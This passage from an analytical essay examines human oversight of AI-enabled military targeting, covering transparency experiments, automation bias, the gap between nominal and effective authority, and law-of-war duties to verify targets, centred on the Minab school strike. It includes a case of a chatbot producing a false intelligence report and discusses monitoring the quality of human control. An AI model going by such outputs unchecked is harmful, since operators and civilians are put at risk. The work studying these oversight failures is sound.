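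The agent's error rate was also very high. Suppose operators performed at the same rates as with the fullest screen, but the system got only 10 of 1,000 recommendations wrong. They would catch about 8 of the errors but also reject about 109 good recommendations. That could be acceptable if a rejection only sends a target back for another look. But the rates would probably change, because people who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking for one.

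### A date that made decisions worse

One US Army experiment tested something close to a label for the age of data, and the label backfired. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 participants each supervised a three-vehicle convoy on a simulated drive through a town. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes to avoid trouble. Each participant decided on 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions, and six of the suggestions were wrong.

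The agent's messages came in three forms, with 20 people assigned to each. The first only recommended a change of route. The second added the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third also added how long ago the agent had received the information, such as one, four or six hours. Messages from a commander stated whether the danger was real or had passed, so a careful participant could work out which suggestions to reject. Meanwhile, participants had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from headquarters.

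Bhaskara reports that people who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the recommendation. Adding the age of the information removed most of that gain. People who saw both the reason and the age did significantly worse than those who saw the reason alone, and not significantly better than those who saw only the recommendation.

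Wright and colleagues had predicted a pattern like this because they expected too much information to overload people. In their summary they attribute it to ambiguity, which seems the better explanation, since a number of hours hardly counts as too much information. A participant who didn't know how long fog lasts couldn't tell whether four-hour-old information was too old. The age gave that participant more to think about without making the decision easier, so they may have fallen back on the agent's advice.

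A second experiment also gave people information about the alternative route. Seeing the reasons for a suggestion then had little effect on how often they accepted wrong ones. Showing the age of the information again seemed to encourage complacency. People performed worse, and they decided faster despite having more to read, which suggests that they had stopped weighing the suggestion. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment.

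Operators still need dates, because the Minab record could not have been judged properly without one, but these experiments count against showing a bare number. Monzon Baeza's ratio, which compares the age of the evidence with the age at which it stops being useful, would remove some of the ambiguity. For the building in the town, "14 months old; use not confirmed since" would be more helpful than "14 months". The experiments tested neither wording, so this is an inference from a failure.

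### Better decisions and greater trust

Designers often want operators to trust a system more, and studies often measure trust with a questionnaire, but greater trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. In Mercado's experiment, trust and good decisions rose together. In the US Army's convoy experiment, higher trust does not seem to have accompanied better decisions. Bhaskara reports that trust was lowest in the group that saw reasons alone, which made the fewest wrong acceptances, and highest in the group that also saw ages. A developer who had measured only trust would have picked the worse screen, though the pattern was weak and the overall difference between the three groups was not significant.

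The same danger appeared in a different form in Dzindolet and colleagues' study, where the explanation raised students' trust in the aids whether or not the aids were any good.

Other results on trust are mixed. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which more transparent displays raised trust only up to a point, and adding information about uncertainty raised it no further. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, trust was higher when the display showed the predicted outcome of an agent's actions as well as its reasons than when it showed reasons alone. When the display also showed uncertainty, trust did not differ significantly from trust in any of the other conditions.

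A slight fall in trust might be the right response to a statement of uncertainty. To find out, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept correct recommendations and how often they reject wrong ones. Of the five studies in Bhaskara's review, only Mercado's reported a separate figure for correct rejections.

### Time, workload and too much information

Published results don't show better labels slowing every decision or exhausting the staff, either of which would make the labels hard to defend. Three of the studies that Bhaskara reviews measured workload with a standard NASA questionnaire, and none found a difference between fuller and sparer displays. Of three that measured response time, two found no effect. In the third, participants guiding soldiers along a route spent longer at each checkpoint when the screen gave reasons.

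These null results are weaker evidence than they seem. In the convoy experiment, participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a message, and then the simulation paused until they decided. No threat came closer while they read, so they could read a longer message without penalty. Time pressure and extra work are the conditions that matter most for a targeting cell, but Bhaskara points out that researchers had yet to test whether either would cancel the benefits of a more open display.

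There is better evidence that extra information can harm decisions even when nobody feels busier. In one of Wright's earlier experiments, people who saw predictions as well as reasons used more fuel than people who saw reasons alone. Selkowitz and colleagues paused their simulation to ask participants what a robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. People who could see predicted outcomes gave the best answers about reasons and consequences, but those who also saw uncertainty did not do significantly better than people with the simplest display. The workload questionnaire did not pick up these differences, so operators' own sense of whether a screen is too full is not a reliable guide.

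Showing uncertainty helped participants in Mercado's study but not in Selkowitz's. The presentation may explain some of the difference, because Mercado's participants read a plain sentence about a specific unknown, while Selkowitz's had to interpret half-transparent blocks and blurred areas around icons. The tasks may matter too, since Mercado's participants had to choose between plans, and uncertainty about a plan bears directly on that choice. If this reading is right, each line on an operator's screen should be judged by which decision it could change. The line about families queuing outside Building 31 could change the decision to approve, but the line about untested software probably couldn't unless it also included what to check.

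### Clicking "accept"

Katrina Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept". This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to GZERO Media's summary, Manson's wider point is that the work behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

Repeated acceptance does not prove bias, however. An operator who accepts 97 of 100 proposals has done a perfect job if the three rejected were the only wrong ones. If only 90 proposals were right, the operator accepted at least seven wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 97% in both cases. Manson's example is worrying because the targeter had so little information on which to base a rejection.

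*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) suggests that the risk of automation bias depends on how much people know about AI. In its survey experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national-security setting, with suggestions from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its suggestions. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The task's difficulty and people's confidence in themselves also affected the results.

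The study compared members of the public who already had different levels of knowledge, so it doesn't show how a training course would affect operators. But it is a reason to doubt that a short introduction to AI makes operators safer, because it might lead them to accept too easily what they would otherwise have usefully questioned.

More recent writing on military AI mostly repeats the older findings. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, writes that automation bias grows under high pressure and stress, as in war, but she cites a 2010 review, so her claim restates the earlier evidence and does not confirm it. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), adds a plausible mechanism. Her example is a system that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave and wrongly flags a civilian with a disability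 because the training data contained few people who move like that. If the operator already finds the person's movements suspicious, the output matches that suspicion and the operator doesn't notice the mistake.

Greipl thinks time limits and other rules that make operators engage with the output may reduce the risk but probably won't remove it. Her argument fits the Kabul strike, where the video seemed to confirm what the strike cell already believed, though it is not experimental evidence. If she is right, contrary evidence will probably help most when it reaches operators before they have formed a view.

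### From the laboratory to a war

Most participants in these experiments were not soldiers. The 60 participants in Wright's first experiment came from a university and the surrounding community, and their average age was 21. Background can change the results. *Leading the Convoy* compared military and civilian participants in the same simulation and found that the two groups experienced the situation differently and made different decisions.

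Operators in a real targeting cell may do better than students, because they know what a launcher looks like and have seen intelligence go wrong. They may also do worse, because six weeks of watching a system be right could lead them to trust it more than a student would while making 18 decisions in an afternoon.

The tasks were also easier than real targeting decisions, and recruiting different participants would not change that. The researchers had made sure that each decision had a correct answer participants could find, whereas at Minab the decisive remark was in a tool that the targeting staff could not see. Nobody died if a participant was wrong, and rejecting a recommendation had no bad consequences, since the convoy stayed on its route or the vehicles followed Plan B. An operator who rejects a real launcher as a target may have to wonder whether it will fire.

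Participants also decided alone, with no superior waiting for a list of targets. Before the strike on Minab, it was reportedly senior commanders who bypassed the warnings on old records. An experiment on individuals can show whether a person notices a warning, but not whether a staff under pressure will heed it.

Armed forces could measure some of this themselves by planting errors in exercises, much as airports test their screeners with images of fake weapons. Suppose an exercise compared the two screens for Building 31, and the true rates of catching errors were those from Mercado's study, 67% with a sparer screen and 81% with a fuller one. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 150 planted errors for each screen. If one target in 50 had an error, staff working at the thousand decisions an hour that Army leaders hope to reach would get through all 300 errors in 15 hours. The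 exercise would need more than 300 errors in practice, because repeated decisions by the same 20 people are not independent.

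## Nominal and effective authority: does hidden processing remove human control?

Exercises with planted errors could measure how many wrong targets operators catch. If operators caught very few, people would still disagree about whether they had control. Some would say the operators were in control, because they had the right to refuse targets, and did a poor job. Others would say they never had control, because software had removed the facts they needed before the targets reached their screens.

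The disagreement involves two kinds of authority. Nominal authority is the formal right to approve or reject a target. Effective authority is the practical ability to do so for reasons that bear on whether the target is lawful and correct. Officials usually assert that humans have nominal authority, as Admiral Cooper does in MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

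The claim that hidden processing leaves operators with only the formal right has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An operator has effective authority over a target only if they can reject it for reasons that bear on it.
2. Those reasons depend on facts about collection, fusion and filtering.
3. Hidden pre-processing withholds those facts from the operator.
4. An operator who approves a target under these conditions therefore has authority in name only.

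Davidovic's argument about language-model agents is about whose judgment explains a strike, whereas this one is about what the operator could have refused. Its conclusion follows from its premises, so critics have to reject or weaken at least one premise.

### A right to refuse without a reason to refuse

An operator who rolls a die for each target and rejects the target on a six affects which targets the force attacks, but doesn't control the targeting in any useful sense, because the refusals have nothing to do with the targets. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace this idea to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action only if their way of deciding responds to reasons for and against it.

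Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turn a similar idea into four conditions for anyone who oversees an AI system:

- causal power: the person can make a relevant difference
- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk
- self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion may prevent
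- fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk

They argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible. If they are right, a force that keeps the relevant facts from an operator can't blame the operator for failing to act on them.

Economics offers a reason to think uninformed approval may be harmless. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) study a superior who has the formal right to decide and a subordinate who may know more. A poorly informed superior does best to rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal, because choosing something else risks a worse result.

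Suppose a commander has time to look into one decision in ten. In the rest, her staff and software have a proposal nine times out of ten, and on average it is worth 80% as much to her as the choice she would have made with full information. Leaving aside the effort of looking into things, the model gives the value of her decisions as a share of the maximum:

- if she approves proposals she has not looked into: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 75%
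- if she refuses them: 10%

She should approve, even though her staff and software then make 81% of the choices. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency shift more real control to subordinates, and a busy targeting cell has both.

The calculation assumes that an unexamined proposal is better, on average, than doing nothing. That is often true of a company's investments, but a wrong strike can be much worse than no strike. If the commander considers a wrong strike 20 times as bad as a right one is good, she should approve unexamined targets only if more than 20 in 21 (about 95.2%) are right. She therefore needs good evidence of how often they are right.

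The first premise holds even when rubber-stamping is sensible, because the commander has effective authority over the policy of relying on her staff and software but not over the targets she hasn't examined.

### Tested instruments

People rightly rely on many instruments they don't understand. A doctor, for example, can act on a blood test without knowing the chemistry. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) cites Fritz's general defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions. If a good test record is enough to justify deference, operators may not need to know how the data behind a target were collected, fused and filtered.

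An altimeter measures air pressure and converts it to a height, using a reference pressure that the pilot sets for the local weather. If the setting is 10 hectopascals too high, an aircraft near sea level is nearly 300 feet lower than the altimeter shows. The pilot needs to know the setting but not how the altimeter works. Similarly, an operator reviewing a proposed target needs to know the date of the image and the number of independent sources.

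*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) quotes an Israeli colonel who drew a similar distinction. He said he was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability", as long as he understood and could monitor what was critical in the process, which is all the second premise requires.

The argument that hidden processing removes human control is too strong in another way, because people can see some good reasons to refuse a target without knowing how the system processed the data. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which security software flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone reviews the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. A commander can also refuse a target because it isn't worth the risk, or because the map shows a hospital next door.

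However, the reviewer in this example had the video. With only a location and the word "threat", the reviewer would have had nothing to check. The second premise therefore holds for errors that the operator cannot detect from the information shown, such as an old label on a sharp new photograph.

### A sealed recommendation

Suppose a commander receives recommendations that contain only a location and the word "attack". In tests, 99% of the system's recommendations were right, but those tests took place in summer over open country. The system is now operating over a town while it is snowing.

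If the test record still applies, a recommendation has a 99% chance of being right. Suppose the figure is 60% if the record doesn't apply. The commander's confidence then depends on how sure she is that it does:

- 90% sure: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 95.1%
- 50% sure: 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 79.5%

If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a right one is good, she needs 95.2%, and even the higher figure is just short of that. To decide whether the tests apply, she would want to know which sensor took the image, when, and in what weather, but the recommendation includes none of this.

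Marijan describes a realistic version, in which a force uses a reconnaissance system in a desert after it performed well in Ukraine. She suggests recertifying a system before using it in new conditions. That could make the 99% figure meaningful without giving the commander more facts about individual targets.

The test also has to measure the right thing. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that a system might reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them without accounting for nearby civilians. Such a system could score 99% at finding vehicles even if many of the strikes it recommended were unlawful.

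Even if the tests matched today's conditions and measured everything that matters, a 1% error rate would mean that three or four out of 340 recommendations were wrong. The commander could decide whether to accept that rate, but she couldn't judge any one target on its merits, so she could avoid the errors only by refusing all 340.

That may be acceptable for shooting down incoming missiles, where waiting can get people killed. Wood and Rebera allow that a commander under great pressure might delegate all the decisions about such targets to an autonomous system. But a force that attacked people or buildings this way should say it had accepted an error rate, not that a commander had judged each target.

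### Two commanders with the same screen

Suppose two commanders, Reed and Shaw, each see a nomination for Building 31 with the label "militia weapons store", precise coordinates and a score of 88%. Only Reed can ask where the information came from and how old it is. Reed asks and learns that two independent informants saw weapons there this week, and both commanders approve the nomination.

The two strikes and their entries in the approval log are identical. But if the evidence had been worse, with the label coming from one informant 14 months ago, Reed could have found out and held back, while Shaw would have approved the strike anyway. Effective authority consists of the ability to discover such a weakness and withhold approval, so a log of approvals can't show whether a commander had it.

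The right to ask about the data behind a target is of little use to an operator who has no time to ask. If Reed handles 170 targets in a 12-hour shift and each answer takes 10 minutes to obtain and read, 72 questions would fill the whole shift, so Reed could ask about at most about 42% of the targets. Reed also can't tell which ones to ask about, because all the screens look equally convincing. A mark beside old or single-source evidence would help Reed choose.

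*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a situation close to Reed's that arose in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot about data on the ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot drew on classified and public information and reached a false conclusion. The analyst missed the mistake and used AI again to format the result as a standard report.

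The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that commanders were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report behind the operation. They discovered that AI had produced its contents and stopped the operation. The officials had effective authority because they could check how the report had been produced and could still call off the boarding. The account rests on four unnamed sources, who also said that similar errors had happened before. An operation against one ship also allows more time for a second look than a list of 340 targets does.

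### Control spread over many people

The third premise is only about what a single operator knows. But designers know where the thresholds are, testers know when the model fails, analysts know the sources and lawyers know the rules. Similarly, people consider an airline captain to be in control of the aircraft even though the captain doesn't inspect the turbine blades before take-off.

Some writers on military AI think the debate should start from this point. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that "control" suggests one supervisor directly overseeing a system, when a hierarchy and a chain of decisions actually lead up to its use. Liu and Xu likewise describe efforts to define different people's tasks and responsibilities throughout a system's life.

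This objection is largely right, so the third premise has to change. Human control depends on whether the processing hides a fact from everyone who could act on it. But involving many people doesn't guarantee control.

Designers and testers finish most of their work before anyone nominates a particular building as a target. They can find out that a model does badly in snow, but only the people handling the target at the time can check whether the record for that building is ten years old.

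Adding reviewers also helps less when they share a blind spot, just as adding reports helps less when they are copies. If five reviewers each catch half of all errors independently, about 3% of errors get past all five (0.5⁵), but if they all read the same summary and miss the same errors, 50% do.

Knowledge and power can also end up with different people. Suppose an engineer knows that the threshold for detecting children is too high but can't stop a strike, while the commander can stop it but has never heard of the threshold. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for a risk, but only if each has both knowledge and causal power. On their account, neither the engineer nor the commander is responsible for the danger to the children, although together they had the knowledge and power to prevent it.

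Someone therefore has to check that the arrangement works. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tests the Pentagon's software acquisition process by applying it to a hypothetical targeting programme. Responsible-AI policy applies to the programme's manager, but the process has no set way to verify, before the main development phase, that the system makes meaningful human oversight technically possible.

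Some control may also lie outside the armed forces. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a person can be nominally "in the loop" while a supplier effectively determines which options that person sees. Its proposed remedy includes state control of software versions, logs and provenance records, as well as the final approval.

### Handlers and trained judgment

Wood proposes that people treat opaque AI systems much as a handler treats a military dog. The handler can't see how the dog reaches a decision, but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. A handler who knows how two Labradors were trained will expect the hunting dog to bolt over any obstacle when told to fetch, and the guide dog to take care. Wood argues that trust between people and machines can likewise rest on familiarity and testing, without transparency.

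His handlers would take part in the system's training rather than just attend a short course. They would learn what data it uses and which mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. They would stay involved in repairs after a deployment. In the field, they would have to halt any strike they judged too dangerous for civilians.

Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. Under their rule, a commander should use an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgment for the decisions ahead, and if other people or more predictable software can't help enough. They add that a person who lacks a minimal understanding of the system's likely mistakes should not deploy it, and that a superior can take the decision away from someone unfit to make it.

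Either proposal would be better than giving the operator only a score. They conflict with the second premise less than they seem to, because Wood's handlers learn a great deal about training data and failures before the operation.

However, familiarity with a system is a poor substitute for facts about a particular target. If the software correctly matches a building to a database entry that is ten years out of date, it is working as usual, and even the most experienced operator would have nothing unusual to notice.

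Handlers also need to see mistakes to learn from them. A dog handler sees at once that the dog has bitten the wrong person, but targeting staff may never find out that they chose the wrong building. More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, and they can't all help train the many models that feed it. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system faster than anyone can fully review it. Wood accepts that new environments will always be difficult for AI and that a single fault can spread across a network of machines, which doesn't happen with dogs.

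The rule about limited judgment has its own weakness. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter of a commander's judgment that runs from 100 to 0. They argue that a commander who delegated tasks to an opaque system should finish the day close to zero, since otherwise she delegated more than she needed to. This discourages unnecessary reliance on AI, but it would leave her with almost no judgment to question the last proposals of the day.

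### When operators have the facts

If a force put every relevant fact on the screen, the operator would have epistemic access but might still lack the other conditions Sterz and colleagues list. A few seconds may be too short to take in a warning. If the operator has only an instant to override, they lose causal power as well.

Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference. Examples include a broken stop button and a refusal that superiors routinely ignore. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured feelings rather than performance, but it suggests that giving operators more facts may help little if they believe refusing is pointless.

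Operators can also be free to refuse but face extra work when they do. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after overriding a system may accept a bad output if they think they couldn't justify rejecting it. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a 10-minute report, an operator who normally spends 72 seconds on a decision could make about eight other decisions in the time each refusal takes. Asking for a one-line reason for both approvals and refusals would reduce the imbalance but slow every approval.

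The operator's role can also create a conflict of interest, because someone judged by the number of targets they produce has a reason not to look for problems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which adopts the four conditions, suggests that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions. That might help a bored reviewer, but probably not one whose commander wants hundreds of targets quickly. Giving someone outside target production the power to refuse targets would address the conflict more directly.

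People may also see a warning and go ahead anyway, as senior commanders reportedly did with the outdated records before the Minab strike. Officers who know that a record is old, and who have the rank and the time to order a check, have effective authority over whether to attack on old evidence. If they decide not to check, they have used that authority badly, and calling it nominal would excuse them. They would have a better excuse if the campaign's timetable had made a delay impossible, but then whoever set the timetable would be accountable for the failure to check.

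### Secret sources

Some facts cannot appear on an operator's screen, even if the operator has the time and authority to use them. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, so even a person with a high security clearance needs separate permission to read about a particular source. An informant may die if too many people know about them. An enemy who learns that a force is listening to a particular phone will stop using that phone.

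Secrecy is often a weak reason to withhold information from a system's own operators. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, toward a military's own operators, from external transparency, toward other countries and the public. She is cautious about external transparency partly because knowledge of how a system works could help an enemy corrupt its data. That risk is a poor reason to keep the age of a photograph from an officer about to order a strike on the building in it. Many of the missing facts are not secret, and the designers just left them off the display.

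When a source must stay hidden, a summary of its reliability can replace some of the missing information. For Building 31, the summary might read, "one informant with direct access; last saw weapons 12 to 18 months ago; six of eight earlier reports confirmed". From the date range, the operator can see roughly how old the sighting is without learning the exact day of the visit, which could identify the informant.

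The operator still couldn't connect the source with other information. Suppose the informant is in a land dispute with the family that owns the building. Only the agency knows the informant's name, and only the operator has read about the dispute in a patrol report, so neither can see that the informant has a motive to lie.

A reviewer with permission to see the source could make that connection, provided that the reviewer also reads the patrol reports or the operator can send questions. The reviewer could answer a question such as "Does your source have any quarrel with the owners?" with just a yes or no. But this gives the reviewer part of the authority over the target, so the reviewer must be able to put the strike on hold. A reviewer who can only write a comment has the same problem as the engineer who knows about the threshold. It would also help if the reviewer came from outside the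 agency that produced the report, since that agency may want to defend its source.

At 10 minutes per target, reviewing 340 targets would take about 57 hours, or one eight-hour shift for seven or eight people. A large headquarters could spare that many, though the reviewers would need access to many compartments, which agencies dislike granting. If nobody with the power to stop a strike is allowed to see the source or question someone who has, a cautious commander could decide as if the source did not exist. Some real targets would escape, but no strike would depend on evidence that nobody could challenge.

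Suppliers' trade secrets pose a smaller problem, because a company can keep the design of its model private and still supply the model's version, its test conditions and a log of the data it used.

### The version that survives

A narrower argument withstands these objections:

1. A force has effective authority over a possible error only if at least one person can both discover it in time and stop or delay the strike because of it.
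2. Some errors concern the data about a single target, such as an old label or a copied report. Testing the system beforehand will not find them, and familiarity with the system will not reveal them.
3. Processing can hide such an error from everyone who is able to stop the strike.
4. When it does, their approval is authority in name only as far as that error is concerned.

Authority comes in degrees, as Sterz and colleagues also hold. An operator may have no way to discover that a building's label is wrong, yet still have effective authority over the choice of weapon, the time of the attack and what to do if a bus appears on the video. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting a loss of human control over AI, therefore recommends that monitors assess the quality of oversight as well as whether a person is present.

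This version separates cases that look alike. One look at a readout would have shown the crew of USS Vincennes that the airliner was climbing, so they had effective authority and failed to use it. In Kabul, word of the children reportedly did not reach the strike cell in time. If the strike cell had no other way to learn of the children, its authority was nominal with respect to them.

At Minab, hidden processing may have removed control from some people but not others. Senior commanders who saw the warnings could have ordered a new look at the site. A staff officer who saw only Maven's recommendation and believed the software checked for outdated records had the same formal right to object, but no reason to do so.

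## What law and military rules require operators to know

The law of war requires a force to try to establish that a target is military before attacking it. An old label or a copied report can lead the force to get this wrong, but the law does not require anyone to show operators the date of their data. What operators learn about their data therefore depends mostly on military policy, which is much vaguer than the law.

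### The duty to verify

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, people who "plan or decide upon" an attack must take every feasible step to check that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the article as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

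The article also requires constant care to spare civilians, so the duty continues after a commander approves a strike. At Minab, parents were getting calls saying that children had survived the first missile and were sheltering inside. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target before the later missiles hit.

Article 52 defines a military objective by what it contributes to military action "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so somebody has to show that a record from 2013 is still accurate. The same article requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a place such as a school is civilian. This presumption gives less protection when software has filtered the data, because it applies only if somebody has a doubt, and an operator who sees a clean label and a precise coordinate may not have one.

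The words "plan or decide" cover a commander who approves a strike, but may not cover an analyst who accepts a detection early in the chain, although everyone after the analyst relies on that decision.

### What "feasible" means

Protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew with one minute to deal with an incoming missile is therefore required to check less than a staff with weeks to prepare a list of buildings.

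Just Security argues that target data must at least be reasonably current, and that data years out of date would probably not meet this standard for a fixed building in a place US forces could observe.

A rough calculation supports this. If comparing a record with a recent image takes five minutes, checking 1,000 fixed targets takes 83 hours, or about one working day for ten analysts. A proper review takes longer, and analysts had several thousand Iranian records to update. But how much checking is feasible for fixed targets depends largely on when the staff start and whether commanders will strike fewer targets if time runs out.

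### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information available at the time. The rule is often traced to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to follow him. They did not come in force, but a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge because the danger had looked real to him.

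The United States applies a similar standard, under which a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful satisfies the duty to attack only military objectives. Just Security takes the stricter view that the target must actually be military, and that a sincere but negligent belief can reduce a person's blame but does not make the strike lawful. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) doubts that a good-faith mistake broke the rule against attacking civilian objects, but thinks the strike almost certainly broke the duty of precaution, which concerns data and on which the two analyses agree.

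Without that duty, a good-faith standard would reward ignorance, because the less a commander sees, the easier it is to call her belief reasonable. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia guarded against this in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after "making reasonable use of the information available".

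### When information in another database is "available"

The 2019 remark about the Minab building was stored in a tool with no link to the targeting database, and it never reached the commanders. Whether it was "available" depends on whether that word means everything the United States had or only what reached the commanders.

Britain took a position between the two when it ratified the protocol. It declared that commanders have to decide based on information from all sources that is "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". Under that standard, the answer depends on how hard the remark was to find. A commander with 20 minutes could not have found it, but a planning staff with several weeks might have, if anyone had told them the other tool existed. Just Security likewise argues that the correct information was available and that the process for bringing it forward failed.

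The US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 is a partial precedent. The United States had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved there three years earlier, but the databases that should have revealed the error still had its old address. A committee that reviewed the NATO campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. It also wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets.

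So "available" can reasonably be read more narrowly when a court is deciding whether to punish a person than when the question is whether a state broke the law. If a fact was held in a tool that wasn't connected to the officer's, that may excuse the officer, who couldn't see it, but it is a much weaker excuse for the state that owned both tools.

### Relying on a system that nobody can inspect

A good test record can justify relying on a system whose workings a commander can't see. But Article 57 requires verifying a target, which takes more than accepting the system's conclusion, so an operator whose system doesn't show the date or source of its data has to look for them elsewhere.

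Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog based in Germany, and *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) both argue that a legal analysis of Minab should not separate human error from the AI that staff were using.

A commander who must decide in 20 minutes cannot feasibly check the date of a record if the platform doesn't show it and getting it from another agency takes an hour. If lawyers judged feasibility only by those 20 minutes, a government could reduce its legal duty by buying a worse display. The duty of constant care covers planning as well as execution, so the better view is that a force must consider verification when it chooses and configures the system. Courts have had few chances to rule on this.

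### The UN mission's finding on Minab

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had broken its duty to take all feasible steps to check whether the school was a military objective, according to The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War*. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians.

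According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the mission found that US forces had not updated the school's entry in their targeting databases or confirmed that the building was military before attacking it. It concluded that these failures "went beyond mere negligence" because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

The finding on verification is the better supported of the two. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in March, as had the legal analyses discussed above. The war-crime finding is more open to challenge because the mission is not a court, it used a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial would, and the United States did not answer its requests for information.

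Lawyers also disagree about the state of mind that a war crime requires. Just Security argues that under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, even gross negligence is not enough, and that an error caused by an outdated database falls well short of intent. Lawfare, a national-security law site, wrote that people who acted recklessly enough might be guilty. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for some attacks on civilians, so the mission's approach had some legal precedent.

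Some critics with no sympathy for the strike still found the UN mission's reasoning thin. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) expressed no doubt that US forces committed war crimes during the conflict, but found the mission's analysis unpersuasive. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

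Recklessness depends on what commanders knew. Just Security thought commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' actions unless someone had specifically warned them that the building was misclassified. The warnings that CNN's sources later described were about the age of the records, not about this building, so they only partly support the mission's finding.

It also matters which risk counts as "substantial". Suppose 500 targets on a list have old records, and one such record in 200 wrongly labels a civilian building as military:

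- chance that a particular target is wrong = 0.5%
- chance that at least one of the 500 is wrong = 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 92%

A commander who approves a whole target list can be almost certain that it contains a civilian building, yet have little reason to suspect any particular one. The mission wrote about the risk to the school. A rule based on what the commander knew about the whole list would suit modern targeting better, but it would be a considerable change to criminal law, under which liability normally depends on what the accused knew about the specific attack charged.

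The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report, and a White House spokeswoman said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), published on a Duke University site, defends describing the US inquiry as complex and agrees that the inquiry must be thorough and independent.

If investigators find someone at fault, a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law would be more realistic than a war-crimes trial, according to Just Security. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school, but they would need a record of what each person's screen showed to connect the failure to a particular person.

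### What military rules promise about data

US joint doctrine comes closest to a working rule. According to Just Security, it requires target data to be current and targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an existing database label. Military lawyers also review targets at each level of command, but a lawyer who gets the same outdated label has no way to notice that it is wrong. The doctrine also leaves target vetting optional.

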